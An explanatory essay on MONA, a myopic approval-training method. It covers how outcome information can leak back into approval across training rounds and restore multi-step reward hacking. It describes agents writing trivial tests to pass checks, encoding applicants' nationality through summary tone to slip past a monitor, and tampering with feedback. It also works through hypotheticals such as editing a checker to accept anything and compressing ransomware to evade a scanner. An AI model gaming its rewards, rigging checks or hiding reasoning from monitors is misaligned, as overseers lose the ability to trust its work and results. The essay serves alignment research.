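# How outcome information returns to approval signals when training is repeated

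## How approval training separates an agent from the results of its actions

Approval training is a group of proposals for training AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over several steps, such as writing software or operating a computer. An overseer (a person, a group or another AI model) judges how useful each action looks for later steps, without seeing what the action led to. This judgement becomes the agent's reward. Supporters hope that the agent will then gain nothing from a scheme whose final result only looks successful.

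Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind produced a small example of such a scheme in *MONA*. They gave the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash simple programming problems to solve in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should return, and then wrote the program. The first step earned reward for valid, correct tests, and the second for the share of those tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code. No part of the reward depended on whether the tests covered the problem, and after about 500 updates of ordinary training the model was exploiting this. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, it wrote the same correct test ten times, in which the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 should come back unchanged. It then wrote a program that returns any list unchanged, which passes all ten tests but cannot sort.

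Ordinary training means reinforcement learning (RL). The agent acts and receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. An outcome is whatever someone observes after the agent carries out an action, including any score that measures success. The pass rate in the second step is an outcome of the tests from the first step, and ordinary RL gives the tests credit for it, which pushes the model towards weak tests.

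Researchers speak of reward hacking when an agent earns high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues divide it into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. Sycophancy is their example: a chatbot repeats a user's own opinion back, and the user rates the answer highly. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy whose high total reward needs at least two steps working together, neither of them sufficient alone. The sorting agent did the second. Its program would fail a decent set of tests, and its tests would do little harm if a real sorting program came after them. (A step ends wherever the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so developers have some say in how much a single step contains.)

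Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward so that it no longer favours the bad behaviour, which works only if they notice the behaviour. An agent that takes a long sequence of actions has more ways to undermine the checks on its later steps. It can also reach situations that no human has seen before, where people have little except the reward itself to judge its actions by. Approval training is meant for cases where the overseer cannot spot the hack.

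### Choosing the action an overseer would rate highest

In a blog post on the paper, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah credit the idea to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who described "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Before each action, such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate every available action if the overseer thought about it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. The procedure includes no goal to achieve in the world. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

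Under approval training, an action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. Christiano accepted this limit, partly because he expected approval-directed agents to fail more gently. A bored overseer who rates actions carelessly will probably produce a half-hearted agent, whereas a designer who gives an agent a slightly wrong goal may get a worse result, because the agent then has reason to hide the mistake so that nobody corrects it.

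The ceiling can still severely limit what an agent learns. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game where experts first took its 37th move for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that their method would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, since no human overseer would have seen its value in advance. Ruling out such moves has no benefit in Go, because the rules define winning perfectly. But where the reward is a poor measure of what people want, a baffling move with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

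### From a decision rule to a training rule

Christiano's proposal is about how an agent picks its actions. Farquhar and colleagues turned it into a way of training agents, which they call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. To see what it changes, it helps to start from the target of ordinary RL:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big( r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + \gamma^2 r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + \cdots + \gamma^{T-i}\, r(s_T, a_T)\big]\Big)$$

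The current step is $i$ and the last is $T$. The state $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, which for the coding agent is the problem and whatever the model has already written. The policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and $r(s_i, a_i)$ is the reward for taking that action there. The sum in square brackets adds up the rewards of all later steps. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to more distant rewards. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the ways the rest of the task might go, given the policy and the environment's behaviour. $\max_{\pi}$ means that training looks for the policy that maximizes the whole expression.

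Myopic optimization deletes the sum, which is the same as setting $\gamma$ to zero. Taken alone, this tends to produce an agent that is safe and not much use, because many necessary actions earn nothing at the moment the agent takes them. MONA therefore adds a second reward in the same step:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big( r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i) \Big)$$

Here $r^I$ is the instantaneous reward, which the environment gives immediately, and $r^A$ is the approval signal, the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out long plans, but the overseer does the looking ahead. In the blog post, Farquhar and colleagues call this "foresight-via-reward", in contrast to the "foresight-via-optimization" that ordinary RL gets from adding up future rewards.

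Ordinary RL trains the coding agent's test-writing step on the rating of the tests plus the pass rate that follows, while MONA trains it on the rating alone. The rating serves as approval because tests matter to the finished program only indirectly. Both methods train the program-writing step on the pass rate because that step comes last. MONA requires only a small change to the software. The researchers cut each recorded attempt into one-step episodes before running the usual RL update.

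Unlike an ordinary reward, the approval signal $r^A$ must not depend on the overseer directly observing an action's consequences. The overseer may still listen to the agent's explanation or spend weeks researching what the action is likely to do. It is a little unclear how strictly to read this restriction. In a comment under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, wrote that for an agent operating a computer he would probably let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that a click opens. He thought this was safe and useful for avoiding silly errors. So he would draw the line somewhere after the first consequence, at a point that depends on how large a step the developers have chosen.

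### What a MONA agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to argue that removing the sum of future rewards from training makes an agent safer, even though its actions still affect the future. In the diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, and special marks show the agent's decision and the quantities that training maximizes, called utility nodes. They use a criterion from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. In a diagram with a single decision, the agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a quantity $X$ exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through $X$, to a utility node. Informally, this means the agent could do better on its training objective if it could set $X$ directly.

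In the diagram for ordinary RL, the action $a_i$ affects the state $s_i$, which affects $s_{i+1}$, and so on to $s_T$. (The numbering differs slightly from the equations above because $s_i$ is now the state that the action immediately influences.) Each state affects a reward, and each of those rewards is a utility node. In the diagram for MONA, only $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$ are utility nodes. The later rewards remain in the diagram, but no arrow leads from them to anything that training maximizes at step $i$. It follows directly (Theorem 3.1) that when taking action $a_i$, an ordinary RL agent has a control incentive on all the states $s_i, \ldots, s_T$ and all the rewards $r_i, \ldots, r_T$, while a MONA agent has one on $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$ but not on any later state or reward.

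Weak tests still make the next step easier under MONA, which is consistent with the theorem, but training does not reward the test-writing step for that effect.

The agent still has an incentive to control the approval signal itself. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well when it won't. Manipulating the overseer within one step is single-step reward hacking, and MONA does nothing to prevent it. In a cruder version, the coding agent could use its second turn to write a program with a special case for each test input that prints the expected answer. David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, said in an interview with Filan (2025) that this sometimes happened, and that the penalty on long code was there to stop it. He defended the approach by arguing that a single step gives an agent less room for tricks than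 ten steps do, so people are more likely to catch them. That seems right for small steps but becomes less convincing as steps grow, and Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to shrink steps to the largest size that they can evaluate accurately.

An overseer can also misjudge the future without being manipulated. Filan described to Lindner an argument he attributed to Richard Ngo, a critic of myopic training, in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the rest and foresees that the book will sell well, but doesn't notice that it will do so as propaganda. The overseer approves the paragraph, and the myopic agent learns the first step of a bad long-term plan. Lindner granted that such a policy could be optimal even under myopic training. He replied that training is much less likely to find it, because the early moves of a multi-step hack tend to look odd to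 a human overseer, who will then rate other moves higher. So far, this claim rests mostly on intuition.

Theorem 3.1 also concerns the incentives that training creates, not what a trained agent will do. An agent might acquire its own goals during training and use a single step to commit its later selves to them. In the blog post, Farquhar and colleagues call this a reasonable concern and offer no guarantee against it.

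### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues trained the coding agent ten times with each method, varying only the random seed, which sets chance details such as the order of the problems. Both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether reward from the program flowed back to the tests. Agents under ordinary RL ended with the higher measured reward, as expected, because ordinary RL maximizes the total and MONA does not. On high-quality tests held back from training, however, the MONA agents did much better. On the sorting problem, the ordinary agent returned the list untouched, while the MONA agent called Python's built-in sorting function. The call added eight characters, which reduced the reward by 0.016 at the penalty of 0.002 per character. The ordinary agent avoided this small penalty and lost no reward for its incorrect program, because the only check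 was ten copies of an already sorted list.

This is good evidence that the backward flow of credit causes the hack, because nothing else differed between the two sets of runs. It is weaker evidence about why the MONA agents wrote good tests. If the rating covers only correctness, a trivial test gets the same rating as a thorough one, and myopic training should not favour either. When Filan raised this, Lindner said that the language model rating the tests was instructed to check validity and correctness, but probably favoured more comprehensive tests anyway. He added that the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He considered the imperfect rater a fair stand-in for a human who has a rough sense that ten identical tests are strange. He may be right, but the incentive to write good tests then probably came from a preference that was not in the rater's instructions, while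 MONA removed an incentive to write bad ones.

The starting point was also artificial. Gemini was already so good at problems of this kind that, to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They believe this subtly affected what the model tried during training.

Farquhar and colleagues report that both sets of agents tried hacking strategies during training, which suggests that the MONA agents did not avoid the hack simply because they never came across it. They tested this more directly in a toy gridworld, where an agent should push one box into a hole in view of a camera but can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then scoring twice. When they started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the habit. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath,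 2026) examined the team's released data for agents trained from scratch in this world and found hacking rates of 91.5 per cent under ordinary RL and 0.0 per cent under MONA. However, the approval in these runs was close to ideal, because the researchers computed it from a policy that already behaved as they intended.

### An approval function that stays put

Theorem 3.1 puts no condition on how wise the approval is or what it favours. In an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, then MONA yields a policy that is optimal for the original multi-step reward. They offer this as proof that short-sighted training need not produce a weak agent, but it also shows why the lack of a condition on approval matters. In the coding task, trivial tests exploit that original reward, so an overseer with this approval function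 would lead even a perfectly myopic agent to write the same ten copies of one test. The agent would hack despite having no incentive to control any later reward, because the approval it receives already includes the expected reward from hacking.

So the protection depends on where approval comes from. If the overseer waits to see what happened before judging, the diagram needs another arrow, from the later state $s_{i+1}$ to the approval $r_i^A$. The action can then once again influence, through the later state, something that training maximizes. Farquhar and colleagues saw multi-step hacking return in a second task, on loan applications, when they based approval on the results of played-out episodes.

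Theorem 3.1 assumes that arrow is absent, and it covers a single decision under a single approval function. Developers usually train an agent more than once. After each round (one cycle of training against a fixed approval signal), they can look at what the agent achieved and revise the signal before the next. In Christiano's sketch, the overseer grows more capable alongside the agent. Outcome leakage occurs when observed outcomes change the approval that later actions receive, by any path. Leakage between rounds does not necessarily break the theorem, since MONA still gives an action no credit for the rewards that come after it. However, each new round can begin with an approval function influenced by earlier outcomes, and the theorem does not guarantee anything about what that function will favour.

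## What happens when approval depends on outcomes within one round

Outcomes can affect approval before any retraining. Before judging an action, an overseer can learn how it may turn out by asking a forecaster, running a simulation or letting the task continue. Farquhar and colleagues consider how much outcomes influence approval to be a key choice in designing a MONA system. They expect more influence to raise measured reward, perhaps partly through reward hacks, and to reduce safety, because training can then find strategies that people struggle to understand. They describe six ways to construct approval, with varying degrees of influence from outcomes, and tested one of the riskier ones with an agent that reviews loan applications.

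### A loan decision with a forbidden clue

The agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, first reads a short application for a $5,000 loan and summarizes the factors that matter for the decision. It then accepts or rejects the application using only that summary. Farquhar and colleagues wanted the agent to ignore the applicant's nationality, but they built the data so that doing so would lower its reward.

The researchers generated each applicant's age, gender, income, education and occupation at random, and set expenses close to income. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped a random 30 per cent of the labels. Finally, they made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. The correct decision therefore agrees with the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and with nationality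 100 per cent of the time. A correct decision earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that relies on cash flow averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while an agent that relies on nationality can reach 1. The researchers preferred the cash-flow agent because it is fairer.

A monitor, which is a separate copy of Gemini that stays the same throughout training, rates from 0 to 10 how far the summary discusses or alludes to nationality. A summary that never names a country but makes it easy to infer should get a 5, and one that uses nationality to guide the decision should get a 10. Each point reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The agent has no private scratchpad, so the monitor receives everything it writes. Under MONA this penalty is the only training signal for the summary, whereas under ordinary RL the summary is also rewarded based on the decision that follows.

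Farquhar and colleagues trained five agents with each method, and the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 out of a possible 1 for both. The MONA agents scored roughly 0.4 on their decisions, the best score possible without using nationality. The ordinary agents scored well above that, which Farquhar and colleagues describe in the blog post as near-perfect performance.

To find out whether nationality caused these decisions, the researchers switched the nationality in each application and kept everything else, including the correct answer. An agent that relied on nationality alone would then get every decision wrong. The ordinary agents' reward fell a long way, while the MONA agents' reward hardly moved. (The researchers plot the fall but print no figure for it.)

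The ordinary agents conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary. One application came from a 38-year-old teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The agent credited her with a very low debt-to-income ratio when she was listed as Welsh, but when she was listed as English, it warned that the same figures left her very little disposable income. The agent sometimes made a fairly strong application look weak by dwelling on missing information such as a credit history, although no application in the dataset contained one.

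The monitor's penalty seems to have had little to do with why the agent hid what it was doing. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality unmentioned and encoded it in the summary. The researchers think Gemini was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training, which limited what it tried. So the experiment is better evidence about what happens when a summary gets credit for the decision after it than about the effect of training against a monitor.

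The good behaviour of the MONA agents also needs explaining, because MONA still rewards the decision step for using any clue the summary happens to contain. Filan suggested to Lindner that summaries of Welsh and English applicants might differ by accident, perhaps because the model associates Welsh applicants slightly more with dragons. Training would then teach the decision step to use the difference. Lindner guessed that the training had been too weak for the agents to learn such a pattern, and was unsure whether they would learn it with stronger training. He added that a single bit of information, Welsh or English, can slip through by accident far more easily than a longer message. Still, MONA does not reward the agent for making an accidental clue clearer, as long as approval for the summary does not depend on the decision.

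### Who finishes the task

When the agent finishes its summary, nobody has made the loan decision yet. To judge how useful the summary is, someone must imagine the rest of the task, get a forecast of it or see it carried out. The six constructions that Farquhar and colleagues describe differ mainly in who finishes the task and whether this happens in someone's head, in a simulator or in reality. The table lists them roughly from safest to least safe.

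| Who finishes the task | What the overseer sees before approving | What earns approval | Hack that becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer, in imagination | The situation and the action | Helping the overseer's own plan for the task | The action fools the overseer on the spot |
| The agent, in the overseer's imagination | The situation and the action | Looking useful for what the agent might do next | The overseer foresees a good result but not the bad way the agent reaches it |
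| The agent, in a stronger predictor's forecast | The forecast | Making the predictor expect success | The predictor foresees the reward from a hack, and the overseer approves it unknowingly |
| The overseer, in a simulator or in reality | The reward the overseer obtained | Leading the overseer to a high reward | The action nudges the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent, in a simulator | The simulated consequences | Leading to simulated results that look good | Any hack that works in the simulator |
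| The agent, in reality | The final reward | Leading to a high final reward | Any multi-step hack that ordinary RL could find |

An overseer who approves only what would help their own plan must be able to carry out the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues consider this one of the safest options but probably too conservative, since people can usually judge plans that they could not have produced. Lindner told Filan that he often reads a research proposal and sees at once that someone should do the research, although he would never have thought of it himself. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that the overseer should often estimate how useful an action is by assuming the agent will carry on, without watching what it does next. They say their main experiments use this kind of approval. The model that rated the coding agent's tests never saw the program, and the loan monitor never saw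 the decision.

The extra freedom creates a risk because the overseer may foresee a success but not how it comes about, as with the book that sells as propaganda. Filan imagined an agent that sets up another optimizer, such as a computer program or a company, and gives it a target. An overseer who approves this step also approves whatever the optimizer does to succeed, including things the overseer would have forbidden. Lindner agreed that approval of this kind brings the outcome reward into the present, and said he had no general way of designing approval to avoid this.

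Filan also pointed out that more foresight doesn't steadily make an overseer safer. An overseer who can't see that an odd step will pay off has no reason to approve it, and one who sees both the payoff and the trick behind it will refuse. The overseer approves the hack when they see the payoff but miss the trick. Lindner thought this was unlikely in a person who works through the future in their head, since anyone who predicts events that well should usually notice what is wrong with them. I find that plausible for a short plan with few hidden parts, but harder to believe for the company.

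The fourth construction requires playing the task out, so the overseer can measure the reward they would get by taking over from the agent instead of only predicting it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals this expected reward exactly, a MONA agent will earn at least as much reward as the overseer would have earned alone. However, the proof covers the reward as measured, including any that comes from hacks. Unlike a prediction, which includes only the effects the overseer can foresee, a measurement also includes effects they fail to notice, such as being talked into a decision by the agent's choice of words.

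Moving the task into a simulator helps only where the simulator differs from the world. If the simulator is perfect, letting the agent finish the task there creates much the same incentives as ordinary RL. If it is imperfect, the agent at least has no incentive to exploit anything the simulator leaves out. A hack that depends on a careless bank clerk gets no reward in a simulation without clerks. Farquhar and colleagues say that a developer could just as well run ordinary RL inside the simulator. Lindner saw another advantage, which he explained with Filan's example of an AI that makes mildly intoxicating chemicals. An overseer who has already taken the chemical may happily approve of it, but one who watches this happen in a simulation still has a clear head and may be suspicious.

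If the overseer lets the agent finish in the real environment and bases approval on the final reward, MONA no longer offers any protection, because the approval signal reintroduces the later rewards that myopic optimization removed.

Farquhar and colleagues left testing the whole range in a realistic setting to later work. Heath tried learned approval models in the camera gridworld and found that hacking did not return, but the agents had learned too little for this result to be very informative.

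### Letting a frozen model make the decision

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on how another model completes the task. They kept the optimization myopic but gave the summary to a frozen model, which training leaves unchanged, and had it make the loan decision. They then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary.

Even with a frozen model, the agents quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and switching an applicant's nationality again changed the decision. Farquhar and colleagues show this effect as curves and give no values. Using a frozen model had seemed sensible because ordinary RL teaches the agent both to plant a signal in the summary and to read it when deciding. A frozen model does not learn, so it cannot help develop such a code. The researchers relate the approach to decoupled approval, an earlier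 proposal against tampering with feedback.

Writing out the approval signal shows why freezing the model did not help:

$$r^A(x, m) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(D(m),\, y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the application, $m$ is the agent's summary, $D(m)$ is the frozen model's decision after reading it, and $y$ is the correct decision. $R$ is +1 if the two decisions match and −1 if they don't, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness in the frozen model. Freezing fixes $D$, but the approval still depends on $y$, which nobody would know without the outcome of the loan. The agent can see the applicant's nationality in $x$, which determines $y$ in this dataset. It can therefore get the most approval by learning which decision will count as correct and writing whatever summary makes the frozen model choose it. This works even if the frozen model can't detect a code, as long as it is more likely to lend after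 a warm summary than after a doubtful one.

Slanting a summary can raise average approval even if the tone sometimes fails. If the tone produces the intended decision with probability $q$, the average approval is $q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$. A frozen model that used cash flow perfectly would earn 0.4 from neutral summaries, so slanting them would raise approval once $q$ exceeded 0.7. The real threshold was probably lower. In an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agents' summaries to a frozen Gemini model and measured how much less reward it earned than the agents did with their own decisions, as a share of the agents' reward. The gap was about 50 per cent for MONA agents, which write neutral summaries. If those agents earned about 0.4, the frozen model earned about 0.2, which corresponds to 60 per cent correct decisions, so slanting would raise approval once $q$ exceeded about 0.6.

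The same measurement tracks how the hack develops under ordinary RL. The gap was small at first, which suggests the agents were exploiting how an untrained Gemini model already responds to tone. It later grew to about the size seen under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues infer that the agents had moved to a better code, which their own decision step could read more easily than the frozen model could. They call the early hack single-step, because it needs little coordination, and compare it to the hack in the frozen-model experiment.

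That comparison doesn't fit well with their description of the frozen-model result as a return of multi-step hacking, because the trained agent takes only one action there, writing the summary, and this action alone earns the approval. One can still call the hack multi-step because it needs a second decision, even though another model makes it. The label matters less than it may seem, because a single-step hack could also go unnoticed. MONA leaves people to catch such hacks, but every statement in the short summary may be true, and a similar slant had already escaped a monitor designed to look for nationality.

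Having another policy finish the task does not always lead to hacking. In the gridworld, the agent gains nothing by blocking the camera because, as Lindner confirmed to Filan, the well-behaved policy behind the approval signal would not use the blocked camera to score again. The agent cannot influence that policy to complete the hack, but it can influence the frozen Gemini model, whose decisions depend on how the agent words the summary. Human overseers are probably more like Gemini, and the same difficulty arises when they judge an action after seeing its consequences.

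### When a forecast carries the outcome

A forecast seems to avoid the problem because the overseer can approve an action before anyone has seen its results. In the blog post, Farquhar and colleagues therefore allow approval to come from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out depending on a future event and the price serves as a forecast. They also allow large forecasting exercises, but not step-by-step rewards that developers work out backwards from outcomes.

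Farquhar and colleagues first list prediction markets as an acceptable source of approval, but later rank them below the overseer's own judgement and warn that they can bring hacks back. They use the loan task to show how. Suppose the overseer opens a market on the reward that the agent's decision will earn. Some traders notice that the agent's summaries are warmer for Welsh applicants, realize that the agent will use this clue to decide correctly, and bet on a high reward. The overseer sees only the high price and approves the summary. Training then reinforces the slant, even though the overseer doesn't know about it and no one has yet observed the decision.

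The dataset's numbers indicate the size of the incentive. If the contract pays the decision reward, a neutral summary should trade at around 0.4. A slanted summary that the agent can decode perfectly should trade at 1, if traders who have spotted the slant have enough money. The agent can gain up to 0.6 in approval by slanting its summaries. If no trader has noticed the slant, both kinds of summary should trade at about 0.4 and the incentive disappears. Farquhar and colleagues present the market as a thought experiment, so it is unclear how fast such a slant would grow from nothing. But MONA rewards the decision step for using even a faint clue, and a market that priced in the clue would reward the summary step for strengthening it.

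The traders have followed the rules of the market, which pays them for accuracy and not for explaining what they know. Farquhar and colleagues call this a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone you hire to serve your interests when theirs are different. They see the same problem in commissioning a research team, although an overseer can ask a team for its reasons and can't get them from a price.

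Theorem 3.1 still applies here, but it does not stop the agent from learning the first half of the hack. The traders set the price before the agent decides on the loan, so the causal diagram has no arrow from the decision to the approval. The agent therefore cannot raise the approval for its summary by changing what happens afterwards, but it can do so by writing a summary that well-informed traders expect to lead to a good outcome. This is enough to teach it the first half.

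A market that accurately forecast all later rewards would restore the sum that myopic optimization removed, and Filan noted in the interview that this kind of approval amounts to ordinary RL. A mediocre market may therefore belong third in the ranking, but a nearly perfect one belongs at the bottom with the constructions that let the agent play out the task.

In a comment on the blog post, a reader raised the related objection that traders might correctly guess that an agent's steps will produce a "good outcome" without understanding how. The reply conceded that with a market one can no longer say that individual humans understand the strategy. In the interview, Lindner went further than the blog post and grouped prediction markets with perfect simulators. He said that if either tells people what will happen and they then rate only the result, future reward becomes part of the agent's present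 incentives. He thought a market might still work if all its participants were as blind to the hack as the overseer, but might fail if some of them foresaw it. That condition is at odds with the reason to consult a market, which is that some traders know more than the overseer does.

The disagreement is about what it means for approval to be independent of outcomes. A market qualifies if this means only that nobody checks what happened. A stricter reading, on which approval must carry no information about what will happen, rules out even a thoughtful human overseer, whose forecasts would be useless without such information. Lindner's position lies between these readings. The overseer may predict success, but only by thinking through how the agent will achieve it, so a market price is not enough by itself, however accurate it is.

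Even a market that satisfied the rule on its first day would eventually have to pay its traders according to observed results. Traders who had profited from the slant in one batch of applications would know to look for it in the next.

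## How results from one round reach the approval of the next

An overseer who judges an action without seeing its results may still have good reason to revise approval afterwards. A step's usefulness depends on what the agent will do next, so an ambitious first step deserves approval only once the agent can manage the rest. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, noticed this problem in their experiments at DeepMind. Their approval signal rated each action by how well things would go if the agent acted perfectly from then on. They wrote that it would ideally have rated actions by how the agent would actually continue. But approval would then have to change as the agent learned, and people might find that an unnatural way to give feedback.

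The easiest way to find out how an agent continues is to look at what it has already done. Anyone who revises approval on that basis closes a loop:

1. Developers train an agent on an approval function $A_k$, which assigns a number to each action $a$ in each situation $s$. The index $k$ counts rounds.
2. The agent acts, and its attempts go into a log.
3. Someone observes the outcomes, such as a pass rate, a repaid loan or a complaint.
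4. An update turns $A_k$ into $A_{k+1}$, and the next agent trains on that.

A simple update moves approval part of the way towards what happened:

$$A_{k+1}(s,a) = A_k(s,a) + \eta\,\big(M_k(s,a) - A_k(s,a)\big)$$

Here $M_k(s,a)$ is the measured return, the average total reward that came after action $a$ in situation $s$ during round $k$. The step size $\eta$ lies between 0, where approval never changes, and 1, where the measurement replaces it. Real updates rarely follow this formula exactly. A developer may retrain a neural network on the log, or an overseer may remember that a trick worked. In each case, the results of earlier actions change what the overseer approves, although nobody consults an action's own results before approving it.

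### Credit that crosses rounds

Suppose first that $\eta = 1$, so that each round's approval equals the returns measured in the round before. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert who provides its approval by treating MONA as one improvement step of policy iteration, a textbook RL method that alternates between evaluation and improvement. Evaluation measures the total reward that follows each action in each situation if the current policy chooses all later actions. Improvement then changes the policy so that it picks the action with the highest total in each situation. In a task with finitely many situations and actions, repeating these two steps eventually produces a policy with the highest possible total reward.

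Farquhar and colleagues stopped after one improvement on a fixed expert. If the previous round's agent takes the expert's place, the loop carries out policy iteration. Observing outcomes and updating approval is the evaluation, and myopic training on the new approval is the improvement:

$$\pi_{k+1}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\Big( r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{\pi_k}(s')\big] \Big)$$

The term $V_{\pi_k}(s')$ is the total reward that the agent from round $k$ earns from the next situation $s'$ onward. Within a round, training gives an action no credit for later rewards. But the approval function includes the previous agent's later rewards, so after enough rounds the agent maximizes the same total as ordinary RL, including whatever it can gain from hacks.

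Credit moves back through the task by about one step per round. Suppose a hack has three steps: an agent gets permission to edit an automatic checker, edits it to accept anything, and submits unfinished work for full reward. In the first round, the agent learns to submit unfinished work whenever it finds the checker already edited, because the reward comes immediately. In the log, an edited checker now leads to high reward, so the update raises approval for editing, and the second agent learns to edit when it has permission. The third agent learns to ask for permission. Learning the full hack this way takes three rounds, while ordinary RL could produce it in one long training run. It also requires a log that contains each of these situations. In the coding task from the original experiments, two rounds could be enough, since the first agent already learns to pass whatever tests it has.

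Uesato and colleagues distinguish between update incentives, which concern the direction in which each adjustment pushes the agent, and convergence incentives, which concern where the agent ends up after long training. The two can differ when results from one round inform approval in the next. Each round pushes the agent towards what the overseer approves of at the time, but over many rounds the agent moves towards whatever produces the best measured results.

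### How a worthless action gains approval

Smaller updates slow this down but need not prevent it. In an example with invented numbers, an agent can choose between an honest action and a hack. The honest action starts with an approval of 0.6 and has a measured return of 0.7. The hack starts with an approval of 0.3, because it looks odd to the overseer, and has a measured return of 1.0, although it is worthless. Approval is the agent's only reward, and each update moves an action's approval 20 per cent of the way towards its measured return.

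| Updates so far | Approval of the honest action | Approval of the hack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 0.636 | 0.552 |
| 3 | 0.649 | 0.642 |
| 4 | 0.659 | 0.713 |

A myopic agent takes the honest action in the first four rounds and the hack from the fifth. Each update is small, but they compound, so after $n$ updates the overseer's original judgement has a weight of only $0.8^n$, which is 41 per cent after four. If the developers instead returned to the original judgement each time and mixed in the latest measurement with a fixed weight $w$, the hack would have an approval of $0.3 + 0.7w$ and the honest action $0.6 + 0.1w$. The hack would then lead only if $w$ exceeded one half, so at a weight of 20 per cent it would never lead, however many rounds went by.

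The figures in the table also depend on someone measuring the hack in every round. An agent that always takes the action with the highest approval would never try the hack, so the log would contain nothing about it. If updates apply only to actions that the agent takes, the honest action's approval settles near 0.7, while the hack's stays at 0.3 until the agent tries it. It takes four trials for the hack's approval to pass 0.7. If the agent tries the hack in 5 per cent of rounds, four trials take about 80 rounds on average.

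A real round contains many attempts. If the agent tries the hack once in 1,000 attempts and a round has 1,000 attempts, the hack appears in about 63 per cent of rounds, and the four trials take a little over six rounds. (This assumes that one observation is enough to move approval the full 20 per cent. A careful developer would give a single result less weight.)

### What brings a hack into the log

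A hack can therefore gain approval through the loop only if something connects it to the recorded results. Chance may be enough to make that connection, because agents explore during training and even trained agents make mistakes. In one experiment by Uesato and colleagues, an agent collected apples in a simulated 3D world where the distance between two movable blocks stored its feedback. The agent could corrupt the feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. One comparison agent learned from the true reward, so it had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, but it still corrupted the feedback in 6 per cent of episodes. A trial rate of 5 per cent is therefore plausible, at least for hacks that are as easy to do by accident as this one.

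Trials are more common when an agent already tends to hack. In the same task, agents trained myopically on approval tampered in 18 or 26 per cent of episodes, depending on the learning algorithm, compared with 78 per cent under ordinary RL. Myopic training removed the reason to seek out opportunities for tampering, but Uesato and colleagues observed that the agents still tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples. Language models may bring a similar tendency from earlier training. If an agent tries the invented hack in half of all rounds, the four trials take about eight rounds.

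The remaining route is generalization from similar actions. An approval model is usually a neural network, which tends to give similar scores to actions that look alike, so good results from an honest action can raise the approval of a hack that resembles it. In the invented example, a model that can't tell the two apart would raise the hack's approval to 0.7 at most, which doesn't put it ahead. But once the hack's approval is above 0.625, a single trial raises it past 0.7. A model that extrapolates trends may give a hack its highest approval before any agent has tried it. For example, if shorter sets of tests have higher pass rates in the log, the model may score a set with one test highest.

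### Selection and incentive

Hacks can spread through the loop even when no agent tries to influence approval. Some hacks happen to work, updates raise their approval, and the next agent takes the actions that now receive higher approval. This is selection. It differs from an incentive, which leads an agent to act in a particular way because doing so will raise the approval it receives later.

Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to earn money by operating a computer and discovers that it can do so by sending ransomware by email. A scanner checks outgoing code for malware. Ordinary RL could teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They argue that MONA would not, because compressing the code doesn't look any better to an overseer, even one who has never worried about compression. That argument is convincing for a single round, but over several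 rounds selection could still favor compression. Some attempts may include compressed files for no particular reason. If those attempts earn more, updating approval towards earnings will raise the approval given to compression, though the overseer may never find out why compression increases earnings. The next agent will then compress its files because the overseer seems to like it.

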